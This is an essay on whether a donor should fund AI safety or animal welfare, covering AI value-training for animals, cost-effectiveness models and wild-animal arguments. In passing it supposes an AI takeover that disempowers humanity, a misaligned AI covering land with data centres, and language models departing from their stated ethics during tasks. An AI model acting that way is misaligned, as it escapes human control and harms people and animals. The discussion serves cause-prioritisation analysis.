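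One argument against waiting is that AI may overturn only some parts of a plan. It might reorganise the poultry industry and change the cost of campaigns, but it probably won't change what makes chickens suffer. If a donor has no idea whether AI will help or hinder her project, the possibilities may roughly cancel out, leaving her current plan as the best bet. A movement that stops work for ten years also loses the people who know how to do it.

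### Outweighed without being undercut

In the first objection in the comments, a reader said the analysis had refuted an argument few people rely on. The reader agreed that much other work looked about as valuable as before, but said the main reason to prioritise AI was that it is a big deal and therefore far more important, and that nothing in the analysis counted against this.

Clatterbuck answered that they had deliberately chosen a narrower and more manageable question. She conceded that undercutting would not be important if other projects were always outweighed and never undercut, but she doubted that this was generally true. Some large factory farming projects, she said, might have huge effects in areas where AI would do little, and others might become more valuable because of AI. For example, if producers were going to use some precision technology to make farms more intensive, a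 campaign to ban it would now look much better. But the reader expected few projects to look substantially better once AI was taken into account.

Her examples are plausible, but they don't answer the objection, because she never compares any of these projects with work on AI safety. She and her co-author say the overall comparison was too big for them to take on. Their analysis gives animal advocates good reason to reject the claim that AI makes their work useless, but not the claim that AI safety does more good per dollar.

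Another reader proposed a milder claim, that AI reduces the expected value of other causes by 50% to 90%. If animal work kept 30% of its value, a campaign that would otherwise have done three times as much good per dollar as AI safety would do slightly less. Clatterbuck accepted that the prospect of an AI solution can take "chunks" out of a project's value, but objected to applying one percentage to a whole cause, because AI could also make problems worse and raise the stakes of decisions made now. The reduction is probably greatest for gains that arrive late, so a campaign that frees hens next year would lose much less of its value than one that hopes to change the law in 2045.

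### Instability also affects AI safety

If upheaval makes plans obsolete, it can also make plans for AI obsolete. A technique that controls today's language models may fail on systems built differently, and a law may regulate companies that no longer lead the field. Anyone who trusts future AI to solve factory farming could also trust it to do the safety research. At the February 2026 summit, some participants considered relying on AI for safety research a workable strategy, while others considered it little more than a hope.

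Safety work may also backfire, a problem that cage-free campaigns mostly don't have. Clatterbuck and her co-author note that people worried about AI catastrophe helped to found and fund AI companies, and may have sped up the development of dangerous systems. A safety project may therefore have a small chance of changing anything and some chance of making things worse. The donor should apply the same discount for uncertainty to that project as to an animal campaign.

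The argument for putting safety work first is that it has a deadline, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks could be close. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That supports funding safety work before the outcome is clear, but only for projects likely to help across many different kinds of AI.

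### What different moral views imply

People who give animals little or no weight have the simplest case for prioritizing AI safety. For them, the deaths of people alive today are enough for AI risk to outweigh animal suffering, even at the panel's lowest estimate. They don't need the undercutting argument, because they already see little value in animal work. They may still prefer to fund global health if it saves more human lives per dollar.

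People who give future people the same moral weight as present people will usually conclude that AI risk far outweighs present animal suffering, provided that the future is long and good on balance. Whether AI undercuts a cage-free campaign should matter less to them, since the hens the campaign frees in the next few years are a tiny part of the total welfare they count either way. Animal work can still matter a great deal to them if it changes the values or laws that advanced AI carries forward. If they also give future animals full weight, they can no longer assume that human survival is good on balance.

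People who give priority to the worst off hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is worse. If they include animals, a caged hen has a very strong claim to help, while people who would never be born have a weak claim or none. They can therefore put animals first even if the expected loss from an AI catastrophe is larger in total. They must decide how to compare well-being across species, though, because otherwise a contented hen may count as worse off than an unhappy person just because she can feel less. They would also give great weight to a catastrophe that left people or animals alive in lasting misery. The undercutting argument could persuade them if AI were about to end factory farming, but the advice to wait would not, because nothing AI does later can compensate the hens now in cages.

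## The case for working on AI for the sake of animals

A person who cares mainly about animals may also believe the forecasts behind the case for AI risk. Aidan Kankyoku argued in March 2026 that for her the two causes have merged. Once transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, he thinks the way it arrives will decide practically everything about how animals fare afterwards. It could come within ten years, before many current animal projects would pay off. He therefore treats animal welfare as one part of a wider effort to make AI go well, and he gives three options to someone who expects such AI soon and wants only to prevent animal suffering:

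1. Carry on with animal advocacy as before.
2. Put everything into getting AI systems to take animals into account.
3. Join the general effort to make AI go well, on the view that people and animals will do well or badly together.

Kankyoku has little hope for the first. Without transformative AI, he would count on no more by 2100 than that farms will be more numerous but mostly free of battery cages, gestation crates and ineffective stunning. He draws on the other two. He says most of the movement's resources should go to projects that can explain how they will make AI go better for animals. But he also suggests a trade, in which animal campaigners help AI safety groups put pressure on AI companies and safety researchers include animals in their plans. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, had already listed other options, including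 pushing harder for results within about five years and switching to protecting AI systems that may themselves be able to suffer.

Kankyoku asks safety researchers not to leave animal welfare to animal advocates, because advocates lack the technical skills. He argues that even if an AI that is good for people had a 90% chance of being good for animals, the remaining 10% chance of disaster for animals would be far too high to ignore.

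Xia (2025), in *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, shows why AI safety researchers and people worried about animals might still need different plans. Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 5% chance of a future that is wonderful for everyone, and a 90% chance of one that is acceptable for people but bad for animals. AI safety researchers will concentrate on the catastrophe, while someone worried about animals may want to concentrate on the third outcome. Xia argues that she should still choose ordinary AI safety work if the catastrophe would be more than 18 times as bad as the third outcome, or if she thinks safety work is easier to do well.

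None of this shows that anyone can influence how advanced AI will treat animals. Kankyoku's advice to move most of the movement's money depends on someone being able to do so, so it matters what the work consists of.

### What the work consists of

Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They later reward particular kinds of behaviour, often by having another AI model grade the model's answers against a document that describes how it should behave. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version a model spec. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* (June 2026) describes these documents as the easiest place to add animal welfare. Anima, which campaigns for farmed animals, was launching a team for this work under Kankyoku.

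A single line in Anthropic's 84-page constitution includes the welfare of animals "and of all sentient beings" among the things its Claude models should weigh. Anima says that the one mention of animals in OpenAI's document is an example of ChatGPT advocating animal welfare in too moralistic a tone. Kankyoku at first thought Anthropic's line explained why newer Claude models did better on tests of concern for animals. He later withdrew this, and now thinks the likelier cause is that Anthropic teaches its models values in general. His correction makes lobbying for one more line look less useful, and better supports another of Anima's aims, moving other companies towards Anthropic's approach.

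Advocates also write benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Companies advertise good scores and may adjust their training to get them. But only a handful of benchmarks cover harm to animals, and no leading AI company has adopted one, according to *Falcon Fund*, the Manifund page of a fund that supports such work. Employees of these companies told advocates they would take a test more seriously if a respected university published it. This feedback led to the Welfare Alignment Project at New York University.

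Another approach is to add concern for animals to a model's training data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, gave one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training on artificial documents that expressed concern for animals, and gave a second copy documents about urban density. After both copies had the usual training to follow instructions, the first scored 55.7% on a test of harm to animals and the second 44.8%. The first also showed more compassion towards people, and the researchers report no significant change on tests of safety and ability. The control group makes this good evidence that such documents can change a small model's answers, but they may not change the conduct of a much larger one. The grantmaker who funded more data of this kind through Manifund's *Animal Welfare Midtraining Data Creation* thought the data unlikely to have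 very large effects at that scale and warned that later training might remove them.

Kankyoku also recommends that campaigners treat future AI systems as their main audience, because news coverage and online discussion end up in training data. This approach looks less promising given Anima's report three months later that companies now select their training documents carefully, and that a few excellent sources are therefore worth more than a large volume of material. Anima recommends improving the Wikipedia pages that deal directly with animal welfare, which a group of volunteers already does.

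The clearest success so far came in 2025, when Anima led a campaign that got risks to non-human welfare into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and most of the leading ones have signed it. Constance Li, who runs the field-building group Sentient Futures, says a small, mostly volunteer team achieved this with essentially no opposition, because the animal industries weren't paying attention to AI regulation. She expects that to change, and says the field can't yet spare the people to make sure anyone enforces the wording.

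### Organisations and money

Sentient Futures, founded in late 2023 as AI for Animals, is the field's main meeting place. More than 300 people came to its largest conference in 2025, and about 300 applied for the roughly 200 places on its spring 2026 course. But by one count from January 2026, at most about a dozen people spent any part of a full-time job on reducing the harm that transformative AI could do to animals, and nearly all of them were building the field rather than running projects.

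In April 2026 Itsi Weinstock, who raises money for animal groups, could name only one organisation working directly on aligning AI to animal welfare, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML). CaML, which carried out the Llama experiment, had moved to Mexico because it couldn't afford the rent elsewhere. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* (Parry, 2026) lists 80 organisations, but many are AI companies, governments and standards bodies that could affect animals without trying to help them. Parry found that the organisations with the most influence over AI generally showed the least concern for animals. An AI research tool assigned most of the scores behind this finding, so it is only a rough guide.

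Little funding is available for this work. *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, which Kevin Xia posted in January 2026, offered grants from a pool supported by Coefficient Giving, The Navigation Fund and the Stray Dog Institute. The organisers thought they could make good use of about $500,000. In April, Weinstock put the pool at $300,000, about 0.1% of the animal movement's yearly budget. He thinks the movement would ideally have put at least 10% of its funds into preparing for a rapid advance in AI, but he doesn't blame it for preferring proven work when it had so little money and no technical expertise.

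More money is on the way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a round of $2 million to $4 million for animal welfare, though it may not pay out until 2027. The Falcon Fund, which started in April 2026 on the donation platform Manifund, makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week. Weinstock, who has donated to the Falcon Fund, guesses that the most urgent projects would cost a couple of million dollars in total. The donor with $1 million could pay for about half of them, whereas in AI safety her gift would add little to the existing funding. It is less clear whether the field has enough capable people to spend the money well.

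### Dickens's comparison

Michael Dickens (2026), who writes about where to donate, tries to work out in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* whether a donor who wants to help animals should fund this work or AI safety in general. Dickens compares two problems. General alignment means getting a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms the best people at every cognitive task, to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. Alignment to animals means making sure the AI's goal is compatible with animal welfare.

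The model assumes that a dollar achieves less when the whole problem costs more to solve. If alignment to animals costs a tenth as much as general alignment, a dollar gets ten times as far. But work on animals pays off only if somebody also solves general alignment, since otherwise nobody can give the AI any goal, and only if an aligned AI would have been bad for animals without that work. Dickens used these inputs, with ranges that he is 90% confident contain the true value:

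| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| How many times cheaper alignment to animals is | 3 to 30 |
| How much spending each early dollar for animals leads to (field-building multiplier) | 1 to 10 dollars |
| Chance that people solve general alignment | 12% |
| Chance that an aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| Badness of the bad outcome for animals, relative to the goodness of the good one | 0.01 to 0.1 |

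The 12% comes from a second model of what alignment might cost and how much people will spend on it. Dickens would have guessed about 20%. The other figures are his judgment. The first comparison multiplies four of them:

*progress per dollar on animals, relative to general alignment = (times cheaper) × (field-building multiplier) × (chance of solving alignment) × (chance that aligned AI is bad for animals by default)*

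The two ranges average roughly 12 and 4, so the answer is about 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3, or 1.7. Dickens gives a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1.

However, progress on the two problems isn't equally valuable to animals. If the good outcome has a value of 1 and the bad outcome a value of −*h*, then alignment to animals gains 1 + *h* by turning a bad outcome into a good one. General alignment brings animals a good outcome 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.7 − 0.3*h* on average. Dividing the first value by the second and multiplying by 1.7 gives roughly Dickens's result that alignment to animals does 2.7 times as much for animals per dollar as general alignment (range 0.34 to 7.9).

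That is close to a tie given how uncertain the inputs are, and modest changes to them reverse the result. The first two results below are Dickens's, and the rest come from putting other values into the same formula.

| Change | Benefit to animals per dollar, relative to general alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| No field-building effect | 0.7 |
| 20% chance of solving alignment | about 4.5 |
| 90% chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | about 0.7 |
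| Bad outcome as bad as the good one is good | about 9 |

Dickens is least sure about *h*. He chose a small value because he expects the good future to be designed for flourishing, but says someone who imagines wild animal suffering spread across the universe could reasonably use 100 or more. Once *h* passes about 2.3, solving general alignment makes animals worse off on average and the ratio becomes meaningless. The calculation also treats a misaligned AI as neither good nor bad for animals, which Dickens regards as one of its main weaknesses. It leaves out benefits to people, so a donor who cares about both people and animals should value general alignment more highly than these figures indicate.

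Dickens's first choice is to campaign for a pause, so that nobody builds superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. He already thought this was a better use of money than further alignment research, but he wasn't sure how it compared with work on animals. Because alignment to animals is not dramatically better than general alignment in the model, he concludes that a pause campaign beats both. On his central estimate, this follows only if the campaign does more than 2.7 times as much for animals per dollar as general alignment research, and he gives no figure for the campaign.

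A pause would also keep factory farms open longer if advanced AI would otherwise have closed them. Dickens accepts a similar delay when he discusses methods for keeping AI under human supervision. He says the delay is bad for animals now but worth it if the extra time leads to a more ethical AI.

### Whether changes made now would last

In 2025 Anima asked Lizka Vaintrob, who works at the research group Forethought, and Ben West how transformative AI should affect animal advocacy. They spent about three days on the question and published their answer that July, calling it very shallow. They advised against moving substantial amounts of money into the field. They argued that a world transformed by AI would be so strange that advocates should count an action's effects in that world as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect those effects to last.

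Vaintrob and West found two such reasons for work on AI values, though they thought both were fragile. Companies may keep using similar training methods, in which case a commitment made now would carry over, and current models help to produce the training data for later ones. But a new method might have no use for a constitution, or a company might drop a rule that annoyed its customers. In the Llama experiment, the effect on compassion towards people survived further training of the same model, but nobody knows whether such effects would carry over to a different and far more capable one.

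Even if an AI's values last, they might not determine what happens to animals. A farmer who cares about hens still has to compete with farmers who use cages, and an AI could face the same pressure. Humans might also keep making the important decisions. Anima partly accepts this in its 2026 essay, which says that AI values matter little if AI remains a tool, moderately if it advises people and enormously if it takes over. The case for training AI to have animal-friendly values is therefore strongest for people who think AI will eventually make most decisions by itself.

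There may also be few animals left to help. Vaintrob and West expect technology to replace farmed animals as tractors replaced oxen, leaving mainly animals that people keep for sentimental reasons. A contributor to *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* (2026) expects the best and worst futures to depend mostly on what happens to humans, and thinks the torture of many people would involve more suffering than a world full of rainforests. Weinstock's answer is to teach AI systems to consider every being that can feel, including animals, people and any AI systems that turn out to be conscious.

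### Whether animal-friendly values could backfire

Vaintrob and West also worry about teaching AI crude values. An AI that had learned fixed beliefs about what is good for farmed hens might keep hen farms going in a gentler form, even if farming would otherwise have died out because nobody needed it. Narrow rules could also interfere with an AI that would have helped people reason better about ethics. Vaintrob and West therefore prefer general values to specific rules about hens.

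In Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* (June 2026), Kankyoku looks for the smallest set of values that would reliably produce a good future for animals. He is 98% confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, but only 70% confident that it should work to abolish their slaughter for food, clothing and research. He would leave many harder questions, such as which lives are worth living, to a wiser AI. But current training can't pass on these degrees of confidence. Compassion and fairness alone may also be too vague, since many intelligent people believe in both and still give animals almost no weight.

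One of his solutions is to train AI on many practical cases where the answer seems clear. For example, an AI that buys food for a company should choose higher-welfare eggs even if they cost more, within reason. He admits that nobody knows whether a system trained this way would reach good conclusions about questions such as whether to alter wild species to end predation.

Kankyoku also reports a political objection from Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If animal advocates lobby companies over the values they train into AI, every other interest group may do the same, and the advocates would probably lose to more powerful groups. Barnes persuaded him for a while that teaching basic principles might be better than teaching specific values. He changed his mind again after studying how easily language models depart from their stated ethics during practical tasks,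 and he now wants them trained specifically on animals. This answers the technical part of the objection but not the political part. Li's experience in Brussels suggests that advocates can win while their opponents are absent. That is a reason to act quickly, but it is also what we would expect if Barnes is right.

Another danger is that an AI could give tiny animals too much weight. If it gave each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ soil arthropods a millionth of a person's weight, together they would count about 1,200 times as much as humanity. An AI that simply maximised total welfare could then manage the planet for their benefit and neglect people. Parry describes a proposal by Tse, Moret, Ziesche and the philosopher Peter Singer that would largely avoid this, because it asks AI systems only to prevent unnecessary harm to animals when doing so requires little sacrifice. Coghlan and Parker object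 that this is sometimes too weak, especially for AI used in farming and animal research. They have a point, since some of the worst practices on farms are expensive to give up.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety, is more hopeful. He thinks an AI with a general principle of mercy towards other species might also spare humans once they no longer control it. The Llama experiment gives this a little support, because the model showed more compassion towards people. But a system that learned the same principle without any sense of proportion could still put the mites ahead of people.

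### Ball's criticism

Siobhan Ball, who spent several years working for animal organisations, thinks the field has misunderstood the problem. In *AI and animal welfare*, Ball (2026) argues that AI systems reflect what people want, which is mostly cheap meat. She expects any concern for animals that advocates manage to add to be superficial, and companies to bypass it as soon as it threatens profit. She asks for one plain example of what a company is planning, what advocates could do about it and how many animals would suffer less. She suggests using AI to develop cultivated meat instead.

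Li replied that people at AI companies care more about animals than most people do, and that some only need a good benchmark to show their colleagues. She said many of them are open to changes that don't reduce profit, safety or ability much. She also said her field lacks the expertise and money for cultivated meat research, which other institutions already support. Weinstock, who has worked on machine learning for meat substitutes, added that the industry doesn't have enough data for the simulations Ball had in mind.

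Li's reply gives a reason to expect cheap improvements but largely concedes Ball's point about changes that would cost companies money. She offered the EU code as an example of what the field had achieved. When Ball asked for others, Li said there was "nothing as concrete", though she mentioned efforts to include animals in safety rules for self-driving cars. Ball still couldn't reconcile the claim that the work is urgent with a strategy of mostly preparing for it. Weinstock thinks effects on animals will be hard to point to until industries rely on AI more heavily, and that until then the main job is to watch how they use it.

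## The case that nobody can tell whether AI safety helps animals

Dickens's model assumes a 70% chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals by default. Jim Buhler doubts that anyone has good enough grounds for such a figure. In a post of 24 March 2026 for the Effective Altruism Forum's *AGI and Animals Debate Week*, he argues that we have no good reason to presume that work to lower the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity is good for animals overall. He doesn't claim that it is bad for them either.

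When Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, put the debate week's question to forum members, Buhler voted 0%, seemingly the most pessimistic answer possible. He explained that he was confident only that people shouldn't believe a good outcome for humans would be good for animals. He didn't think they should believe the opposite either, and he wanted people to choose between causes without relying on any assumption about it.

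### Why the answer depends on wild animals

Buhler assumes that life on farms is bad on balance, and argues as follows:

1. Animal farming on any significant scale depends on people being in power, so an AI that killed or disempowered them would probably end it.
2. Preventing such a catastrophe therefore leads to more suffering on farms, if only until people abolish farming themselves.
3. AI safety can then be good for animals overall only if it also makes wild animals better off, by more than it adds to the suffering on farms.
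4. Nobody has given a good reason to expect that.

The first two steps extend an older argument about charities that save human lives, often called the meat-eating problem. People eat meat, so saving their lives increases the number of animals on farms. Someone who lives 50 years longer because of a malaria charity would account for about 550 farmed land animals, at the world average of about eleven a year. The real number is probably much lower, because families who need free bed nets tend to eat little meat and may have fewer children once more of their children survive.

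Those qualifications don't help when everyone's life is at stake. Suppose an AI takeover would close the farms in 2035, while humans who stayed in control would close them in 2060. At today's numbers, preventing the takeover adds 25 years of farming, or a trillion years of life for farmed land animals. In the debate thread, a forum member counted cultured meat as a possible benefit of AGI for farmed animals. Buhler replied that the end of farming can't be credited to AI safety, because farming would not have continued without the humans AI safety saved.

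He admits that a misaligned AI could in theory keep the farms running, but thinks this very unlikely. A takeover might also leave many people alive, and some of them might still keep animals. It is therefore uncertain how much a takeover would reduce animal farming, but hard to dispute that it would reduce it.

### Four ways wild animals might benefit

People might settle other planets and fill them with happy animals. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has invited utilitarians to consider this, but Buhler knows of nobody who argues it will happen. He expects anyone who wanted to create huge numbers of happy beings would choose people or digital minds instead.

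AI safety might also preserve wildlife, because a catastrophe that killed all humans could destroy most wild animals too. This benefits animals only if their lives are worth living and it is bad for them never to exist. Most people who write on wild animal ethics think wild animals' lives are generally not worth living. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* argues that strong belief in this view is unwarranted, which is a much weaker claim than that wild animals' lives are good.

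People may deliberately help wild animals once they have the technology, but Buhler argues that concern for suffering humans didn't cause may remain a fringe interest, however kind people become to farmed animals. Large interventions in nature could also easily backfire. Any success would have to make up for the harm people do in the meantime with painful pesticides, underwater noise and wildfires.

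The most popular argument that AI safety helps animals is that people will unintentionally reduce the number of wild animals by taking over their habitats. That is a benefit if wild animals' lives are bad. Buhler objects that nobody can reliably tell whether the long-run effect will be a reduction, so any probability assigned to it rests on a judgement that no evidence can check.

The arguments from preserving wildlife and from reducing it can't both be right, because the first assumes that wild lives are good and the second that they are bad. Each also depends on whether there would be more wild animals under human control or after an AI takeover. Suppose someone is 65% confident that there would be fewer under human control, and 60% confident that wild lives are bad. If the two questions are independent, human control is better for wild animals when both beliefs are true or both are false.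 The probability of that is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4, or 53%, so moderate confidence on both questions leaves someone almost evenly uncertain about whether human control is better for wild animals.

Buhler adds that even a real benefit to wild animals might be too small to outweigh the extra farming, because an AI takeover would end farming completely, while humans who stayed in power would come nowhere near ending wild suffering. But the benefit needed looks smaller than he suggests. The world's roughly 10¹⁹ soil arthropods together live through the trillion extra years of farmed life in the example above in about three seconds. Even if a year of a mite's life mattered only a millionth as much as a year of a farmed animal's, and both lives were bad, keeping arthropod numbers 1% lower for ten years would offset the extra farming. Raising them by 1% for ten years would double the harm. Anyone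 who gives arthropods even that much weight should expect the effect on wild animals to determine whether AI safety helps or harms animals overall.

### Adelstein's 65%

In *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (2025), Matthew Adelstein leans towards thinking that humans will reduce animal suffering in the long run, "at maybe 65% confidence". He shares the pessimists' view of wild lives, so he wants there to be fewer wild animals, and he uses the number of arthropods as his measure.

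People have clearly reduced insect numbers so far, but the long-run effect is harder to work out. The species that survive a mass extinction tend to be small and fast-breeding, and a warmer planet may support more insects. But ecosystems recover slowly. Adelstein cites research showing that ocean plankton communities were exceptionally unstable for 1.8 million years after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and that the number of species took about 10 million years to recover. He guesses that the loss of productivity outweighs the shift towards fast breeders.

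Some of his evidence is thin. He asked ChatGPT to rank habitats by their number of arthropods, and he uses species diversity as a rough guide to the number of animals, though he admits the two are quite different. He thinks it is fairly clear, however, that people will keep wild populations down as long as civilisation survives and doesn't spread wildlife to other planets.

Adelstein also argues that counting insects can reverse the meat-eating argument. By his estimate, each dollar donated through GiveWell prevents about 14,000 years of insect life in the short term, because more people means fewer insects. Someone who cares about chickens but not insects could therefore regret a donation that someone who cares about both would welcome. He says the long-term effect could be hundreds or thousands of times greater, but then puts it at a trillion years of insect life per dollar, about 70 million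 times greater, without showing how he reached that figure. The larger figure assumes that the activities of people alive today will keep insect numbers 1% lower for a million years.

Buhler asks why 65% is more reasonable than 37%, a figure that would reverse the conclusion. He also mentions Vasco Grilo, who argued that people would reduce wild animal populations and that this would be good, but decisively changed his mind a few months later.

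Another problem with applying the 65% estimate to AI safety is that it doesn't compare human control with AI control. Adelstein mostly compares a world with people to one where people are gone and nature recovers, though he notes that whatever wipes out humanity would probably devastate ecosystems too. A misaligned AI might instead cover the land with power plants and data centres. That could remove far more wild animals than people ever have, which would be an improvement if Adelstein is right about wild lives.

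### The broader case for human survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether human survival is good overall, counting everyone who might exist over millions of years, most of whom they expect to live in space. They began by projecting today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals into such a future. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. Using the square root gives small wild animals much more weight relative to people. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts a thousandth as much as a person, instead of a millionth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that changing any of several shaky assumptions could also reverse the result.

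Their main, more general argument is that powerful people or machines in the future will probably want things we would approve of after careful reflection, or things we are neutral about. They are much less likely to want exactly the things we think are bad. So if these people or machines deliberately create vast numbers of beings, most of those beings should have good lives.

This supports optimism about the future as a whole, but gives little reason for optimism about animals. People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat and were indifferent to the chickens, not because they wanted them to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that such indifference could have devastating side effects. Many happy digital minds could also outweigh animal suffering in their total without making animals any better off. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued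 Human Survival*, notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for digital minds too.

They project the historical decline in wild animal populations into the future. They also think that even if people took wildlife to other planets, there would probably be fewer animals per person than now. Buhler objects that they give no argument for either claim, although advanced technology could change the trend dramatically. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* adds a reason to want humans to survive whatever the trend. If only humans could ever end the suffering in nature, human extinction that left nature intact would make that suffering permanent.

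Uncertainty is a fairly weak reason to favour survival, Brauner and Grosse-Holz found, even though later generations could learn more before deciding whether to settle space. When they modelled a future whose value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the freedom to decide later added only 0.07. People good enough to cancel a harmful expansion would probably have carried it out decently anyway, and those likely to cause the worst suffering wouldn't cancel it.

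They conclude that reducing extinction risk is positive on many moral views, though their main conclusion covers only causes of extinction other than AI. They think preventing extinction by misaligned AI is probably good too, even if one mainly wants to reduce suffering, because such an AI would probably spread through space with no concern for the minds it created. That is a reason to prefer human control, but it mostly concerns digital minds.

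Others in the debate thread were also willing to judge. Erich Grunewald expects technology to make concern for animals easier to act on, and thinks a superintelligent AI could help wild animals, which people don't currently know how to do. Dickens stood by his estimate of roughly 70%. Yet *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* (Dickens, 2026) describes how far his confidence has fallen over a decade in which nobody observed an aligned superintelligence. Buhler can fairly cite this as a sign of how little constrains such estimates, though people who change their minds after hearing better arguments may also be getting closer to the truth.

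### Whether it makes sense to refuse a probability

The donor has to do something with her $1 million, and on the usual theory of rational choice, whatever she does implies a probability. Let *B* be the good that a gift to AI safety does for people, *A* the size of its effect on animals, and *p* the probability that this effect is good. If a good effect and a bad one would be equally large, the gift is worth

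*B* + (2*p* − 1) × *A*

At Adelstein's 65%, this comes to *B* + 0.3*A*, and at Buhler's alternative of 37%, it comes to *B* − 0.26*A*. If *A* is ten times *B*, the gift is worth 4*B* at 65% and −1.6*B* at 37%.

She could keep the whole range from 37% to 65% instead of picking one number. As long as *A* is less than about 3.8 times *B*, the gift is good at every probability in the range, so she can make it. Above that, the gift is good at some probabilities and bad at others, and she can't say whether to make it.

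Keeping a range of probabilities is different from answering 50%. At exactly 50%, the effects on animals cancel out, so any benefit to people, however small, decides the matter. Buhler says that judgement calls on this question probably do no better than chance, but she thinks she doesn't know enough to treat the effects as cancelling out. Even odds also don't always give a neutral result. A forum member called MaxReith gave 50% to each question he couldn't answer and still got a slightly negative result, because he thought people might create biospheres on other planets and multiply wild suffering many times over.

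A well-known objection to keeping a range of probabilities is that it can lead a donor to turn down a certain gain. Suppose one project does 15 units of good if human survival is good for animals and 10 units of harm if it is bad, and a second project has the payoffs reversed. Each project does good in expectation at some probabilities in the donor's range and harm at others, so she may decline both, even though together they would have done 5 units of net good either way. She can avoid this by judging the two projects as a package, but only if she knows that both are available.

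The harder problem is justifying the range. If 65% is arbitrary, so are the ends of a range from 37% to 65%. She could widen it to cover every probability from 0 to 100%, but then she could hardly judge any action that might affect large numbers of wild animals, including some animal advocacy. When people eat less meat, for example, farmers need less cropland, and insects may multiply where wild vegetation grows back. This problem affects cage-free campaigns less because they mainly change how hens live, though higher egg prices could still affect the number of hens and the amount of feed farmers grow.

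Refusing to give a probability is therefore coherent, but a donor who does so consistently will lose her reasons for funding many other causes as well as AI safety. Refusing also gives her no more reason to hinder AI safety than to support it.

### Three ways to defend AI safety anyway

Buhler accepts that AI safety may still be worth funding. He objects to the claim that it reliably helps everyone, and he discusses three ways to defend funding it without that claim.

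Supporters of AI safety can openly favour some species over others. They might hold that an animal's welfare matters far less than a person's, or that people will vastly outnumber animals in the long run. In the formula above, either view makes *A* small compared with *B*, but both views are contested. Even if the total is positive, supporters also have to show that AI safety does more good than helping people in ways that probably don't harm animals. Buhler's example is treating cluster headaches, a severely painful condition.

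Another defence, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects nobody can predict and act on the rest. If AI safety clearly helps people and nobody can tell what it does to animals, then bracketing counts only the benefit to people and favours AI safety. But the answer depends on how one groups those affected. If people and wild animals are grouped together, the total effect on them is unknown, because the unknown effect on wild animals is much larger than the clear benefit to people. Someone could therefore set aside that whole group, keep only farmed animals, and conclude that AI safety is bad. Buhler sees no obvious reason to favour putting humans in one group and all other animals in another.

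Buhler also doubts whether bracketing is right even when the grouping is settled. In his example, deal A gives you $20 and has a further effect on your money, perhaps around $1,000, but you have no idea whether it is a gain or a loss. Deal B gives you $1 and nothing else. If you use bracketing, you ignore the unknown effect and take deal A, but only deal B is certain to leave you better off. He says he feels conflicted about the choice.

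The last defence is to pair AI safety with work for animals, so that the combination benefits both people and animals. The animal work must not harm people enough to cancel the benefits of AI safety, and there must be enough of it to make up for any harm AI safety does to animals. Nobody knows how much animal work would be enough. If a dollar of safety work could at worst do as much harm to animals as a dollar of animal work does good, the donor would have to give half of her $1 million to animals. If the possible harm were ten times as large, she would have to give them about $909,000. If it were a thousand times as large, she would have about $1,000 left for AI safety.

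Work on AI for animals may be a better offset than a cage-free campaign, because its benefits, like the possible harm, could grow with the influence of advanced AI. But there is so little evidence that its effects would last that she can't tell how many dollars of it would offset a dollar of safety work.

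## How much an animal's suffering counts beside a human's

A donor who divides her money between AI safety and animals needs some rate of exchange between human and animal welfare. Health economists measure harm to people in DALYs, or disability-adjusted life years, where one DALY is a year of healthy human life lost. Animal suffering can go into the same unit if one multiplies four numbers:

*DALYs = (probability that the animal is sentient) × (welfare range) × (how far a condition pushes the animal towards its worst state) × (years)*

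An animal is sentient if it can feel pleasure or pain. Its welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can feel, as a fraction of the same distance for a human. The third number measures how bad the animal feels, from 0 if it feels neither good nor bad on balance to 1 if it feels as bad as it can.

Rethink Priorities illustrates the method with hypothetical figures for hens. Human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and hen welfare from −5 to 5, so a hen's welfare range is 0.1 of a human's. A caged hen is halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Moving a hen out of a cage therefore improves her welfare by 1.25 points. A DALY is the loss of a year at the top of the human scale, or 50 points, so the move averts 1.25 ÷ 50 = 0.025 DALYs a year.

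This assumes that both scales are symmetrical around zero. If hens could suffer much more than they could enjoy themselves, and their scale ran from −9 to 1, their welfare range would still be 0.1, but the same move would avert 0.045 DALYs.

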